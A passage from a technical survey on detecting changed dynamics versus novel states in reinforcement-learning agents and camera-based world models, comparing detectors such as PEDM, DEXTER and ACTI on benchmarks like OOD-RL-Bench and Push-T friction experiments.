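Nasvytis and colleagues designed a fault that a one-step score should miss. Their simulations contain random noise from the start of each run, and the fault changes only how the noise at one step relates to the noise at earlier steps. In the sled's case, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 m/s would first occur in random order, then in long stretches of the same sign after the fault. Each error would still have its usual size, so a detector that examines one step at a time would have almost no evidence of the fault.

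PEDM had an average AUROC of 0.59 when this noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the dynamics. DEXTER, which examines 10 steps together, was the best detector in 28 of the 30 settings. The noise makes successive one-step residuals correlated, so they contain the information needed to detect it, but PEDM discards their signs when it squares the distances.

With ordinary severe faults, the ranking was usually reversed. In Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71.

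DEXTER also did better than PEDM on most of the minor faults, but its results in Cartpole are doubtful. Haider and colleagues had found that these faults, which change a parameter by about 1%, did not affect the policy's reward. In their tests, four of the detectors that used only the state had AUROCs of 0.23 to 0.27, because each run starts with a brief, unusual movement that scores higher than anything after the fault. Nasvytis and colleagues report no AUROC below 0.5. DEXTER's AUROCs for the minor Cartpole faults are 0.72 to 0.76, roughly what those four detectors would get if their scores were reversed. Its alarms also came sooner for the minor faults (after 42 to 48 steps) than for the severe ones (50 to 200 steps). The minor-fault results may therefore reflect the start of the run more than the fault.

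### Separate results for novel states and changed dynamics

Of these researchers, only Prashant and colleagues reported separate results for novel states and changed dynamics. To test novel states, they left the environment unchanged and compared frequently visited states with predictable outcomes to rare states with unpredictable ones. To test changed dynamics, they altered parameters such as gravity, mass and length. They compared their own detector, COTD, with UBOOD, an older detector that scores only the uncertainty of the agent's own network.

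| Task | COTD, novel states | COTD, changed parameters | UBOOD, novel states | UBOOD, changed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Ant | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Pendulum | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| CartPole | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The two detectors performed about equally well on novel states, averaging 0.84 for COTD and 0.83 for UBOOD. When the parameters changed, COTD's average fell to 0.75 and UBOOD's to 0.56. The rare states may have been easy to identify, since the test compared the two extremes. They also had both sparse coverage and random outcomes, so the figures don't measure novelty alone.

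COTD's guarantee on the share of faults it detects applies only if faulty transitions have errors at least as large as normal ones. This is because COTD sets its threshold from errors on normal runs, which controls how often normal transitions exceed it. With a single network, a threshold that guaranteed 95% detection on that basis would also flag 95% of normal transitions. COTD uses five networks and raises an alarm only when all five errors exceed the threshold, which reduces false alarms but can also cause it to miss faults.

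DEEDEE simplifies DEXTER. It replaces the 794 statistics with the average of the recent values and a measure of how close the latest value is to the earlier ones:

similarity = c · exp(−Σ(x_latest − xᵢ)² / w²)

Here c and w are fixed constants. According to Aljaafari and colleagues, this cuts the computation by a factor of about 600 and raises accuracy by about five percentage points on average. They conclude that many kinds of fault change the same few simple statistics of trajectories. If so, those statistics are efficient for detecting that a fault has occurred but poor for identifying which kind it is.

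### OOD-RL-Bench and the clean twin

A detector's score can rise or fall over an episode even if nothing is wrong, as it does after the unusual start of a Cartpole run or as a lander approaches the ground. A benchmark that compares late, faulty steps with early, normal ones measures this trend along with the fault.

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, removes the trend by pairing every faulty run with a run that has the same random seed but no fault. It compares the two runs' scores at each step after the fault begins, a method called matched-time comparison.

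To measure the size of the problem, Mittag and colleagues labelled the last two-thirds of each fault-free run as faulty. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate, still had an AUROC of 0.81 on these runs. On real faults, switching to matched-time comparison lowered its average AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54 and PEDM's from 0.94 to 0.87.

The benchmark uses one trained policy in LunarLander. The state has eight variables, and at each step the policy fires one of three engines or none. Eight detectors learn from 30 normal runs. Each of the nine faults has 20 test runs of up to 500 steps, and the fault starts at step 166. For the five observation faults, the software edits the recording after the run has finished. The other four faults act during the run, so the policy responds to their effects. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC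 for each fault.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Observations displaced | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% | 0.0 |
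| Observations delayed | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Actuator stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Dynamics scaled | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Dynamics scaled for one action | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |
| Dynamics scaled gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |

Averaged over all nine faults, PEDM scored 0.874, window statistics 0.839, kernel density 0.730 and ensemble disagreement 0.720.

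The software scales the dynamics by multiplying every change in the state by a constant factor. The AUROC of 0.927 is for a factor of 2.2, the strongest setting in the paper's comparison of severities. At a factor of 1.15, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608.

The figure of 0.636 for the one-action fault needs a different interpretation. This fault applies only when the policy fires the main engine, but every step after the onset counts as faulty. Suppose that a share f of those steps involve the main engine, and that a detector identifies them perfectly but scores the remaining steps like normal ones. Its AUROC would be

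f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2

An AUROC of 0.636 would then correspond to perfect detection on 27% of the steps. The paper doesn't report how often the engine fired, so the low AUROC could reflect a weak detector, a policy that seldom fired the engine, or both.

PEDM's alarms were slow, with an average delay of 272 steps over the nine faults. A run without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps, the number of steps left after the onset, and PEDM never raised an alarm for the one-action fault. It was slow because its threshold equals the highest score on a set of held-out normal transitions. In a later study, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores instead. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps, though on a different set of faults, and alarms went off on 5% of normal steps. The detector using window statistics was much faster on the scaled dynamics in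 OOD-RL-Bench, with a delay of 27 steps and an AUROC of 0.899.

### Fifteen detectors in six tasks

The later study introduced a detector called ACTI, short for action-conditioned transition irreversibility. Mittag and colleagues started from the problem that a large prediction error may only mean that a transition is hard to predict. They trained one model to predict the next state from the current one, and another to work out the current state from the next. If a transition is hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should partly cancel in the difference

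i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

where q_f is the forward model and q_r is the reverse model. ACTI measures how far this difference lies from its normal value at that time step, in standard deviations, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The study compared 15 detectors in six tasks, with 10 separately trained policies per task. Mittag and colleagues set the fault strengths before running any detector, to avoid choosing strengths that favoured a particular one. They used five levels for each fault, based on how much the fault altered the trajectories or actions. Of the 54 combinations of task and fault, 15 failed this step, for example because a stronger setting had a smaller effect. Only four faults passed in all six tasks, and the headline averages include only those.

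| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 |
| PEDM | 0.917 |
| Forward prediction error | 0.911 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 |

The reverse model did not improve the AUROC. Without it, ACTI scored 0.002 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant, and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend using only the forward model. At the middle fault strength, averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, and comparing each score with its normal value at the same time step added 0.009. Using the action as an input added 0.010 across all fault strengths. In an earlier pilot with a single policy and no clean twins, the estimated gain from using the action was 0.09.

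CUSUM did badly in both studies, averaging 0.495 in OOD-RL-Bench and 0.740 in the later one. This is consistent with its theoretical optimality, which requires a likelihood ratio between the old and new dynamics. In the later study, the detector instead summed how far each state variable was from its normal average, so it was closer to a density score than to a test of the dynamics.

### Results for friction and mass

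The headline averages measure little about how well a method detects changes in friction or mass, because three of the four faults corrupt the observations, through noise, dropped readings or displaced values, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. The AUROC of 0.864 for ensemble disagreement therefore mostly measures how well it detects bad sensor readings.

The scaled-dynamics faults are the closest substitutes for changes in friction and mass, but they passed the screening in at most three tasks. Mittag and colleagues excluded constant and gradual scaling from the three simulated walking-robot tasks because the strongest settings made the simulation unstable. They excluded the one-action version from those tasks and from LunarLander for other reasons, such as too few distinct levels of effect. The appendix gives separate results for the remaining cases, averaged over the five strengths. Acrobot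 is a two-link pendulum that must swing upwards, and Breakout is a simplified video game.

| Fault | Task | Kernel density | Ensemble disagreement | Forward prediction error | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics scaled | LunarLander | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Dynamics scaled | Acrobot | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Dynamics scaled | Breakout | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Scaled gradually | LunarLander | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
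| Scaled gradually | Acrobot | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Scaled gradually | Breakout | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Scaled for one action | Acrobot | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Scaled for one action | Breakout | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In LunarLander and Acrobot, ensemble disagreement was slightly better than guessing, while scores that use the observed next state did clearly better. PEDM's average of 0.79 in LunarLander is well below its 0.927 in OOD-RL-Bench because the 0.79 includes weaker faults and ten policies.

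The exception is Breakout, where ensemble disagreement did better than PEDM on both general scaling faults and about as well as forward prediction error. This is probably because the fault alters the observations passed to the policy, not the physics of the game. The software scales the changes in the observations, which can produce inputs that no real game would contain. An input-based score can detect those directly.

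Even in the other two tasks, scaling only crudely imitates a change in friction or mass. Multiplying every change in the state by 2.2 makes all motion larger, whereas friction slows motion and extra mass alters only the response to forces. Few tests change mass directly. In the comparison by Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM's AUROC for severely altered body mass was 0.90 in Cartpole but only 0.56 in Reacher, a robot-arm task. DEXTER scored 0.66 and 0.73, respectively. PEDM scored at least 0.95 on the other four severe faults in Reacher, so a detector can perform well on most changes to the dynamics and still miss one.

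### How changed dynamics lead to unvisited states

Kernel density was the best detector of the stuck actuator, with an AUROC of 0.919, even though its score is computed from the state alone. The policy and the environment form a closed loop, so when an engine does not respond to commands, the craft soon drifts into positions and speeds that it never reached in training, which changes the density score. Mittag and colleagues warn against interpreting this result as detection of the actuator fault.

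A simple calculation shows how little a high AUROC can reveal about the dynamics. Suppose that a density score doesn't respond at all for the first 45 steps after the fault, which was its average delay here. The craft then enters novel states, and for the remaining 289 steps the score separates the faulty run from its twin perfectly. The AUROC would be

(45 × 0.5 + 289 × 1) / 334 = 0.93

which is about what the benchmark measured. A detector that is completely blind to changed dynamics can therefore get an excellent score if the test continues long enough after the loss of control. For safety, those first 45 steps are the most important, because the craft may still be recoverable.

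The clean twin doesn't solve this problem because it is matched by time step, and the two runs' states diverge once the fault begins. Mittag and colleagues intentionally include these later consequences, since an operator wants an alarm whatever triggers it. But the resulting score combines the ability to respond to changed dynamics in familiar states with the ability to respond to novel states.

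The same confound can inflate the results of prediction-based detectors. A model's errors often grow in states it has no data for, so PEDM's score may rise partly because the craft has drifted away from the training data. Its AUROC of 0.927 on the scaled dynamics therefore doesn't measure only its sensitivity to the change in dynamics.

Haider and colleagues' results show how much the policy matters. The table compares PEDM with a score based on distance to the nearest training states, both for faults too small to affect the policy and for severe faults.

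| Task | Loss of reward, severe faults | Nearest-neighbour distance, minor → severe | PEDM, minor → severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2% | 0.27 → 0.49 | 0.55 → 0.96 |
| HalfCheetah | 15% | 0.50 → 0.92 | 0.53 → 0.93 |

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the faults disrupted the running motion, and the distance score detected them almost as well as PEDM did. In Cartpole, the policy corrected for the faults and kept the cart and pole close to their usual states. PEDM still detected the faults, but the distance score did not.

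Of these benchmarks, Cartpole comes closest to holding the visited states fixed, but it does not do so exactly. The distance score's baseline in this task is about 0.27, not 0.5, because of the unusual start of each run. Under severe faults the score rose to 0.49, which suggests that the cart and pole moved somewhat outside their usual range.

### A test with the visited states held fixed

A simulator makes an exact test possible, because software can place the robot in any state. The procedure would be:

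1. Record states and actions from normal runs.
2. Reset the simulator to each recorded state and apply the recorded action under the old dynamics.
3. Reset it to the same state and apply the same action under the new dynamics.
4. Score both transitions, and calculate the AUROC between the two sets.

Each state and action would occur equally often in both sets, so every fixed input-based score would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any other value would indicate a software error. A prediction-based detector's AUROC would measure only its sensitivity to the new rule.

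The opposite test would keep the old dynamics and start the robot in states missing from the training data. A detector meant to signal changed dynamics should not respond to such states. Prashant and colleagues' test of novel states comes close to this design. The displaced observations in OOD-RL-Bench do not fit it, because the software edits the recording without simulating what would happen next. The edit also enlarges the differences between successive states, so the displaced sequence no longer follows the old dynamics.

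The table shows the results the two tests would give for the sled, with the Gaussian process as its model. Each case is compared with normal transitions at 2 m/s.

| Test | Density or distance | Raw residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, 30% of speed lost per step instead of 10% | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 2 m/s, 12% lost instead of 10% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 m/s, friction unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

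As before, only the normalised residual separates much rougher ground from a novel speed. At 5 m/s it is 0.38, so it would be less likely to raise an alarm than during normal running. The change in friction in the middle row is so small that a detector would have to accumulate evidence over many steps, as CUSUM does.

Detectors that accumulate evidence, or that examine several steps together as DEXTER does, need a modified test. One option is to repeat the single-step resets many times and give the detector the residuals in sequence. Another is to let the robot continue for a few steps after each reset and report the AUROC separately for each step since the change. The visited states would begin to differ after the first step, but the results would show how much of a detector's performance was present at that step and how much appeared only as the states diverged.

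On a physical robot, exact resets are rarely possible. Researchers could instead compare only states and actions that occur both before and after the fault, weighted by the shared distribution that DISDE uses. The two sets of runs would need to overlap enough, so this would work best with a policy that keeps control despite the fault, as in Cartpole. If the robot falls over within a few steps, the runs will have hardly any states in common.

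## Friction and lighting experiments on camera-based world models

Most of the benchmarks above give the agent its state as a short list of numbers. A robot with a camera gets images instead, and many recent world models predict features of the next image rather than its pixels. An encoder turns each frame into a set of numbers called a latent, and a predictor computes the next latent from recent latents and an action. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes a widely used example, DINO-WM, which keeps its encoder, the pretrained vision network DINOv2, fixed and trains the predictor to minimise the squared distance between its output and the next frame's latent. To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal, tries many action sequences in the model, and picks the one whose final latent is closest to the goal's.

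The predictor outputs a single latent with no standard deviation, so a monitor cannot normalise the residual by σ. It can use only the disagreement of an ensemble, available before the robot acts, and the raw residual, available afterwards. Both are distances between latents and have no physical units, so Khan and Šiljak compared them with errors in the position of a simulated object.

### A block on a slippery floor

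Their task was Push-T, with the pusher and T-shaped block described earlier. They trained three DINO-WM predictors on a bootstrapped set of 4,000 recorded episodes. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to read the block's position from a latent. The physical error is the distance between the probe's reading from the predicted latent and the block's true position in the simulator, measured in pixels of a frame 512 pixels wide. The block is 120 pixels across in that frame.

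Each of the 200 runs was paired with another that had the same starting state and actions, but in one of the two, something changed partway through. At every step, the models predicted one step ahead from the last three real frames. A planner usually looks further ahead by feeding the model its own predictions, but then a change in the world never reaches the model's input. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a separate problem with longer predictions: disagreement in recurrent world models does not reliably reflect the error that builds up over many imagined steps.

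The table gives each quantity as a ratio to its value in the unchanged twin, so 1 means no response.

| Change | Physical error | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block rises from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Something shoves the block 80 pixels (at that step) | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

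On the slippery floor, predictions of the block's position became almost three times worse, while disagreement fell by about a quarter. A disagreement alarm with its threshold set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Disagreement rose most, to 1.13, after a change in lighting that did not affect the physics. A sluggish arm changed none of the measures, so that test gives no reason to prefer either score.

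The shove is close to the fixed-state test described in the previous section. At the step when it happens, the model's input is identical in both twins, so the ratio of disagreement between them must be 1.00 whatever the ensemble has learned. The residual set off an alarm in 85% of runs at the same 5% false-alarm rate. Two steps later, the frames showed the displaced block, and disagreement was 0.74 times that in the unchanged twin.

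Khan and Šiljak checked whether the amount of movement could explain these results, because disagreement generally rises as the block moves more (rank correlation 0.57). On the slippery floor the block moved almost twice as far per step, which should have raised disagreement. When they compared only steps with similar movement, the fall in disagreement became larger. The ratio was 0.86 among the fifth of steps with the least movement and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the other four fifths. After the same check, they discarded another result, a fall in disagreement across runs with steadily higher friction, because it occurred mainly because the block moved less.

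The fall on the slippery floor is still surprising, since the proof about input-based scores implies no response rather than a negative one. One explanation that fits the figures is that the models treat a sliding block as if it were at rest. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher is touching it, but on the slippery floor it also slides by itself. If the models use only the latest frame, they cannot detect this sliding when the pusher is not beside the block, so all three would make the same wrong prediction that the block stays where it is. This would also explain why the fall was smallest among the steps with the least movement.

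### Whether the predictor uses the motion in its input

DINO-WM receives three frames, and the changes between them show how fast the block is moving, so the model could in principle detect that it is sliding. Khan and Šiljak tested whether the fixed encoder loses this evidence or the predictor fails to use it.

To test the encoder, a classifier was trained to tell the latents of three-frame windows on the slippery floor from those of the unchanged twin. Its AUROC was 0.77, so the latents do contain some evidence of the change. The AUROC was 1.00 for lighting, but only about 0.6 for the friction switch and the sluggish arm, compared with 0.88 for a classifier that used raw pixels. In those two cases, the encoder seems to lose much of the evidence. The 0.77 may be too high, because the block ends up in different places once the floor changes, and the classifier may have learned to recognise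 those places instead of the sliding.

A test of the predictor changed the two older frames in its input and kept the current frame and the action. The static version replaced the older frames with copies of the current one, which removed all motion. The swapped version used older frames from a different run. The test was repeated on the DINO-WM model released by its developers, which had far more training than the study's own three models.

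| Older frames | Prediction error, relative to real frames | Disagreement, relative to real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Static, slippery floor, released model | 0.975 | (single model) |
| Static, slippery floor, the three new models | 1.017 to 1.028 | about 1.05 |
| Swapped, both floors, all models | 1.06 to 1.65 | 1.24 to 1.28 |

Removing the motion made almost no difference, even though the block typically moved 46 pixels and turned 17 degrees over the three frames. The released model's median error in the block's position went from 16.4 to 16.1 pixels. Substituting another scene made a much larger difference, so the predictor does use the older frames, but not to estimate how the block is moving.

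The predictor has little need to compare frames in the training data. On the normal floor, the block stops when the pusher stops touching it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. The predictor also receives the pusher's velocity as a separate input. All the data came from one level of friction, because the original software applied its friction setting in the wrong place and left the contact between pusher and block frictionless. A predictor can therefore fit the data perfectly without representing friction.

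*Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about actions. A recording shows only what followed the action the agent took in each state. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, no number of recordings can show what the other actions would do. In both cases, a model can predict its training data well and still lack information needed later.

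### How this differs from the general argument

The proof that input-based scores miss changed dynamics assumes that the input contains no evidence of earlier outcomes. This is true at the step of the shove, but not a few steps after the floor becomes slippery, when the three input frames show the block sliding. Disagreement could have risen then without contradicting the proof, but it didn't because these predictors had not learned to use the evidence.

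Training cannot make disagreement respond before the outcome reaches the input, but training on several levels of friction might make it respond a few frames afterward. Khan and Šiljak think this would probably work for friction, but that the problem would return with anything else the training data had held constant. Other designs give the model more history. *FlowMo-WM* (2026), for example, has a separate branch that infers hidden drift from the last 32 steps.

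Khan and Šiljak also expect that a more varied ensemble would not help, since its members cannot disagree about evidence that none of them uses. That is reasonable if no member uses motion, but they tested only members with the same architecture and encoder. A different encoder or training method might produce a member that uses motion. Even then, disagreement might not rise, because the members would still agree if they all detected the sliding and extrapolated it in the same way.

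### How far the result extends

The experiments cover one task and one type of world model, and the ensemble is weak. Its three members had about 5% of the released model's training steps, and their feature error on new episodes was more than twice as high. Better-trained members would probably disagree less overall, which could change how often an alarm goes off. Better training is less likely to reverse the main finding, because each result is a ratio to an unchanged twin and the history test had the same result on the released model. The disagreement results can't be checked on the released model because it is a single predictor.

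The simulator is deterministic, so the experiment doesn't show how disagreement behaves when outcomes are random or sensors are noisy. The probe is also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels on real frames, compared with 7.9 pixels for the predicted block position. Khan and Šiljak therefore recalculated the physical errors against the probe's reading of the true next frame, which cancels any error the two readings share. This raised the ratio for the slippery floor from 2.79 to 3.04 and lowered the ratio for the friction switch from 1.45 to 1.35.

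Some support comes from a different kind of model, DreamerV3, which learned its own encoder and had a memory of earlier frames. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested it on a simulated car seen by a camera. In one zone of the map, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An ensemble score stayed low across the map, including inside the zone, while the residual rose when the car entered it. The other safety filters they compared, including one based on that ensemble score, let the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter grew more cautious as the residual rose and steered the car away in time.

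That filter considers every latent within some radius of the prediction and acts on the most dangerous one. It sets the radius from past residuals by adaptive conformal inference:

α_next = α_now + λ(α_target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last residual exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α, which makes the next radius larger. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches the target even if the dynamics change, and this result doesn't require exchangeability. However, Cao and Bansal also cap the radius so that the filter doesn't react to latents that no real scene would produce. With the cap, their guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a slippery zone that the calibration runs lacked would break that condition.

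### Disagreement under unfamiliar behaviour

Unlike Khan and Šiljak's experiments, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* kept the physics fixed and changed the behaviour of a simulated two-legged runner. It used five predictors on the same DINOv2 encoder and compared the predictors' disagreement with their error in predicting image features five simulator steps ahead.

The rank correlations mentioned earlier were 0.678 under task behaviour (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719) and 0.027 under random behaviour (−0.029 to 0.080). Another experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately. Disagreement predicted error less well as either moved away from the task behaviour.

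Disagreement could still have detected the random behaviour, since it could have been high for every random action and yet useless for ranking those predictions by error. Detection is enough for a monitor that only has to recognise unfamiliar situations, but a planner choosing among unfamiliar actions needs the ranking.

The comparable figure for Khan and Šiljak's ensemble in normal running was 0.56, measured one step ahead and against physical error. Ensemble disagreement is thus a fair guide to the familiar situations a model handles badly, even though it did not detect the slippery floor.

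Combining disagreement with distance from the training data helped in the original five predictors, but not in the world models TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. Compared with disagreement alone, the same formula lowered the rank correlation from 0.776 to 0.756 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.417 to 0.388 for LeWorldModel.

The paper also shows why feature error is an imperfect substitute for physical error. It compared how different actions changed LeWorldModel's predicted features with how they changed the real ones. The predicted and real changes pointed in similar directions overall (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means the same direction). But the part of the predicted change that represented the runner's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A residual averaged over all the features could therefore be small even when the predicted effect on speed, the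 quantity that mattered, was wrong.

### Tests of "surprise"

Much of the 2026 work on these models calls the residual "surprise". The name comes from violation-of-expectation studies in developmental psychology, which compare infants' reactions to possible and impossible events. The argument is that a world model has learned some physics if its prediction error rises when something impossible happens.

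*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on its own model, which learns its encoder and predictor together. An object suddenly changed colour in some runs and jumped to a random place in others. The jump raised the residual significantly in all three tasks. The colour change caused a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. DINO-WM's residual rose after both changes in Push-T and in a navigation task, but after neither in a task with a robot arm and a cube.

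In *No Gaussian Required*, Boylan and Hokamp (2026) tested a variant of LeWorldModel by editing recorded transitions. In Push-T, replacing the action with one from another recording raised the error to 9.6 times its normal value on average, and replacing the outcome raised it to 40 times. With the original training method, the ratios were 152 and 1,246. Boylan and Hokamp warn against ranking the models by these ratios, because each ratio depends on how small the model's normal error is. With both methods, the edited transition had the larger error in at least 99.95% of cases.

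These tests are much easier than detecting a change in friction. No level of friction would explain an object jumping across the scene, whereas the friction switch in Khan and Šiljak's experiment raised DINO-WM's residual by only 30%. The swapped action is the most relevant edit because it resembles an actuator that no longer does what the agent commands. But it may also pair a state with an action that never occurred there in training, in which case it tests novelty as well as changed dynamics.

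Researchers also disagree about how a model should respond to visual changes. Maes and colleagues treat a weak reaction to colour as a good sign. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026), however, includes sudden brightness changes and colour swaps among the violations that should produce high surprise in a good model, so by its standard an alarm after a lighting change would be a success.

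Averaging can hide a real violation too. DINO-WM divides each frame into 256 patches, so if errors are normally equal across patches and a change doubles them in 10, the average rises by only 4%. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) compares such averages with errors measured only where and when the violation occurs. A robot's monitor has to find that place and time itself, whereas a benchmark's designers can mark them in advance.

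### When prediction error reflects the physics

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) check the residual most directly, in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. In part of their work, they used DINO-WM to make one-step predictions on Push-T over 256 episodes. They either gave the model the reverse of the pusher's actual action or shifted the colours in the frame it had to predict. The table compares the effects with the ordinary difference between a moving scene and a still one.

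| Difference between the two cases | Rise in squared feature error |
|---|---|
| Reversed action instead of the correct one | 0.003 |
| Shifted colours instead of the original ones | 0.050 |
| Ordinary movement instead of a still scene | 0.157 |

The wrong action increased the error, so the model does use the action. But the colour shift had an effect 16 times as large, and ordinary movement had one about 50 times as large. A fixed threshold on this residual would mostly separate moving scenes from still ones. The robot arm's raw error in an earlier section had the same weakness.

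In another of their experiments, a ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at the level of the platform or keeps falling. Each movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other. V-JEPA2, a large video model, was given the first 12 frames and predicted features of the remaining 36, a much longer prediction than the others here. Its average error was higher for stopping in both settings. The impossible event therefore had the larger error over the gap, as expected, but the result was reversed on the platform. With a single error threshold set on separate scenes, the model wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible, including every ball that landed normally on the platform.

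V-JEPA2's features contained some of the missing information. On a different set of videos, a simple classifier used them to tell possible from impossible events with 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. As with DINO-WM and the sliding block, the features contained information that the model's own score did not reliably measure.

These results limit what Khan and Šiljak's residual of 2.08 means in practice. They compared each slippery run with an identical run on the normal floor, which removes most of the ordinary variation in difficulty, but a deployed robot has no identical run for comparison. The block also moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, and movement alone can raise the residual. Even after they matched steps by distance, physical error rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 among the three fifths of steps with the most movement, so the predictions were worse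 even when the block moved equally far. Matching steps by distance for the residual too would show how much of its rise came from the floor.

A monitor could reduce this problem by dividing the residual by disagreement, a rough substitute for the missing σ. The published ratios can be divided directly because they are geometric means over the same runs. The scaled residual would have risen by a factor of 2.08/0.77 = 2.7 on the slippery floor and 1.30/1.07 = 1.2 after the friction switch. Scaling would help most where disagreement tracks ordinary difficulty, but the scaled residual would also rise if disagreement fell for reasons unrelated to the dynamics. In the PushT test of edited recordings described earlier, scaling by ensemble spread slightly lowered the AUROC.

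The direction of the residual may be more informative than its size. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) keeps a visual world model fixed and looks for a transformation of the action that would explain the observed outcome. It treats the model's usual prediction error as noise and limits the false-alarm rate. For example, if a motor started to move the arm only half as far as commanded, halving the action in the model's input should make its predictions match the observations again. Poor lighting would be unlikely to cause errors that this change fixes. But the method depends on the change in dynamics looking like a different action, and a block that keeps sliding after the pusher has left it may not match any action.

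## Experiments with models that infer the current dynamics from recent history

The distinction between novel states and changed dynamics depends on what the state includes. So far, we have treated friction as part of the rule P(s′ | s, a). It could instead be a hidden variable z that the sled has no sensor for. The full rule P(s′ | s, a, z) then never changes. Rougher ground is a value of z that the training data covered thinly or not at all, so changed dynamics become a kind of novelty. This is the strongest objection to treating the two mismatches as distinct, because a model that could infer z might need only one kind of alarm.

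### Friction as a hidden variable

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives each version of a task its own hidden parameters θ, which stay fixed until the next version begins, and writes the dynamics as T(s′ | s, a, θ). According to *Hidden Parameter Recurrent State Space Models For Changing Dynamics Scenarios* (2022), a hidden variable of this type "unifies dynamics across tasks as a single global function".

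The rule that an agent without a friction sensor experiences is an average over the hidden variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_z P(s′ | s, a, z) · p(z | s, a)

When the sled's friction rises from 10% to 30%, only the last factor in the formula changes. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula for a walking robot with an arm. It compares the robot's motion under sideways forces of 0, 30 and 60 newtons. The average response differed for each force, so changing the mix of forces would shift the overall average even if the response to each force stayed the same.

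The objection is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help an agent whose input is still only (s, a). The agent needs an input that contains evidence about z.

### Estimating friction from the last few steps

Suppose the model's input includes the previous speed as well as the current one. If the sled slowed from 2.0 to 1.4 m/s, the model can estimate z as 1 − 1.4/2.0 = 30% and predict a next speed of 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 m/s. With the old friction, it would have predicted 1.26 m/s.

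The change in friction now affects the input too. In the training data, speeds near 1.8 m/s followed a speed of 2.0, and 1.4 never did. The probability of two successive speeds, s₀ and s₁, is p(s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀), so a density score for the pair (its negative logarithm) is

−log p(s₀) − log P(s₁ | s₀)

The first term measures how unusual the earlier speed was. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the transition. For a sled that starts at 2 m/s, the first term is the same on both surfaces, while the second rises from −1.4 to 6.5. The conditional shift has thus become a shift in the inputs, and a density score responds to it. But only the second term responds, and it depends on the observed outcome, so it responds no sooner than a residual would. During the first step on the rougher ground, the history still comes entirely from the old surface.

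Ensemble disagreement may also rise on the rougher ground. Suppose several models train on surfaces that reduce the sled's speed by 5% to 15%, and all learn to estimate this fraction, z. One model multiplies the speed by 1 − z for any z, while another treats everything above 15% as 15%. They agree on all the training surfaces. On the rougher ground, where a sled moving at 1.4 m/s loses 30% of its speed, the first predicts 0.98 m/s and the second 1.19 m/s. If training had covered friction up to 40%, both would have learned to predict 0.98 m/s correctly, and disagreement would have stayed low. For such models, disagreement depends on how well training covered the current friction, not on whether the friction has changed.

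### When a model can learn to do this

The training data must include different values of z. If every record comes from one surface, estimating friction does not improve a model's predictions, as Khan and Šiljak found when their ensemble failed to detect a slippery floor. They suggest repeating the test with a predictor that receives the block's motion as input or can infer the dynamics from a short history.

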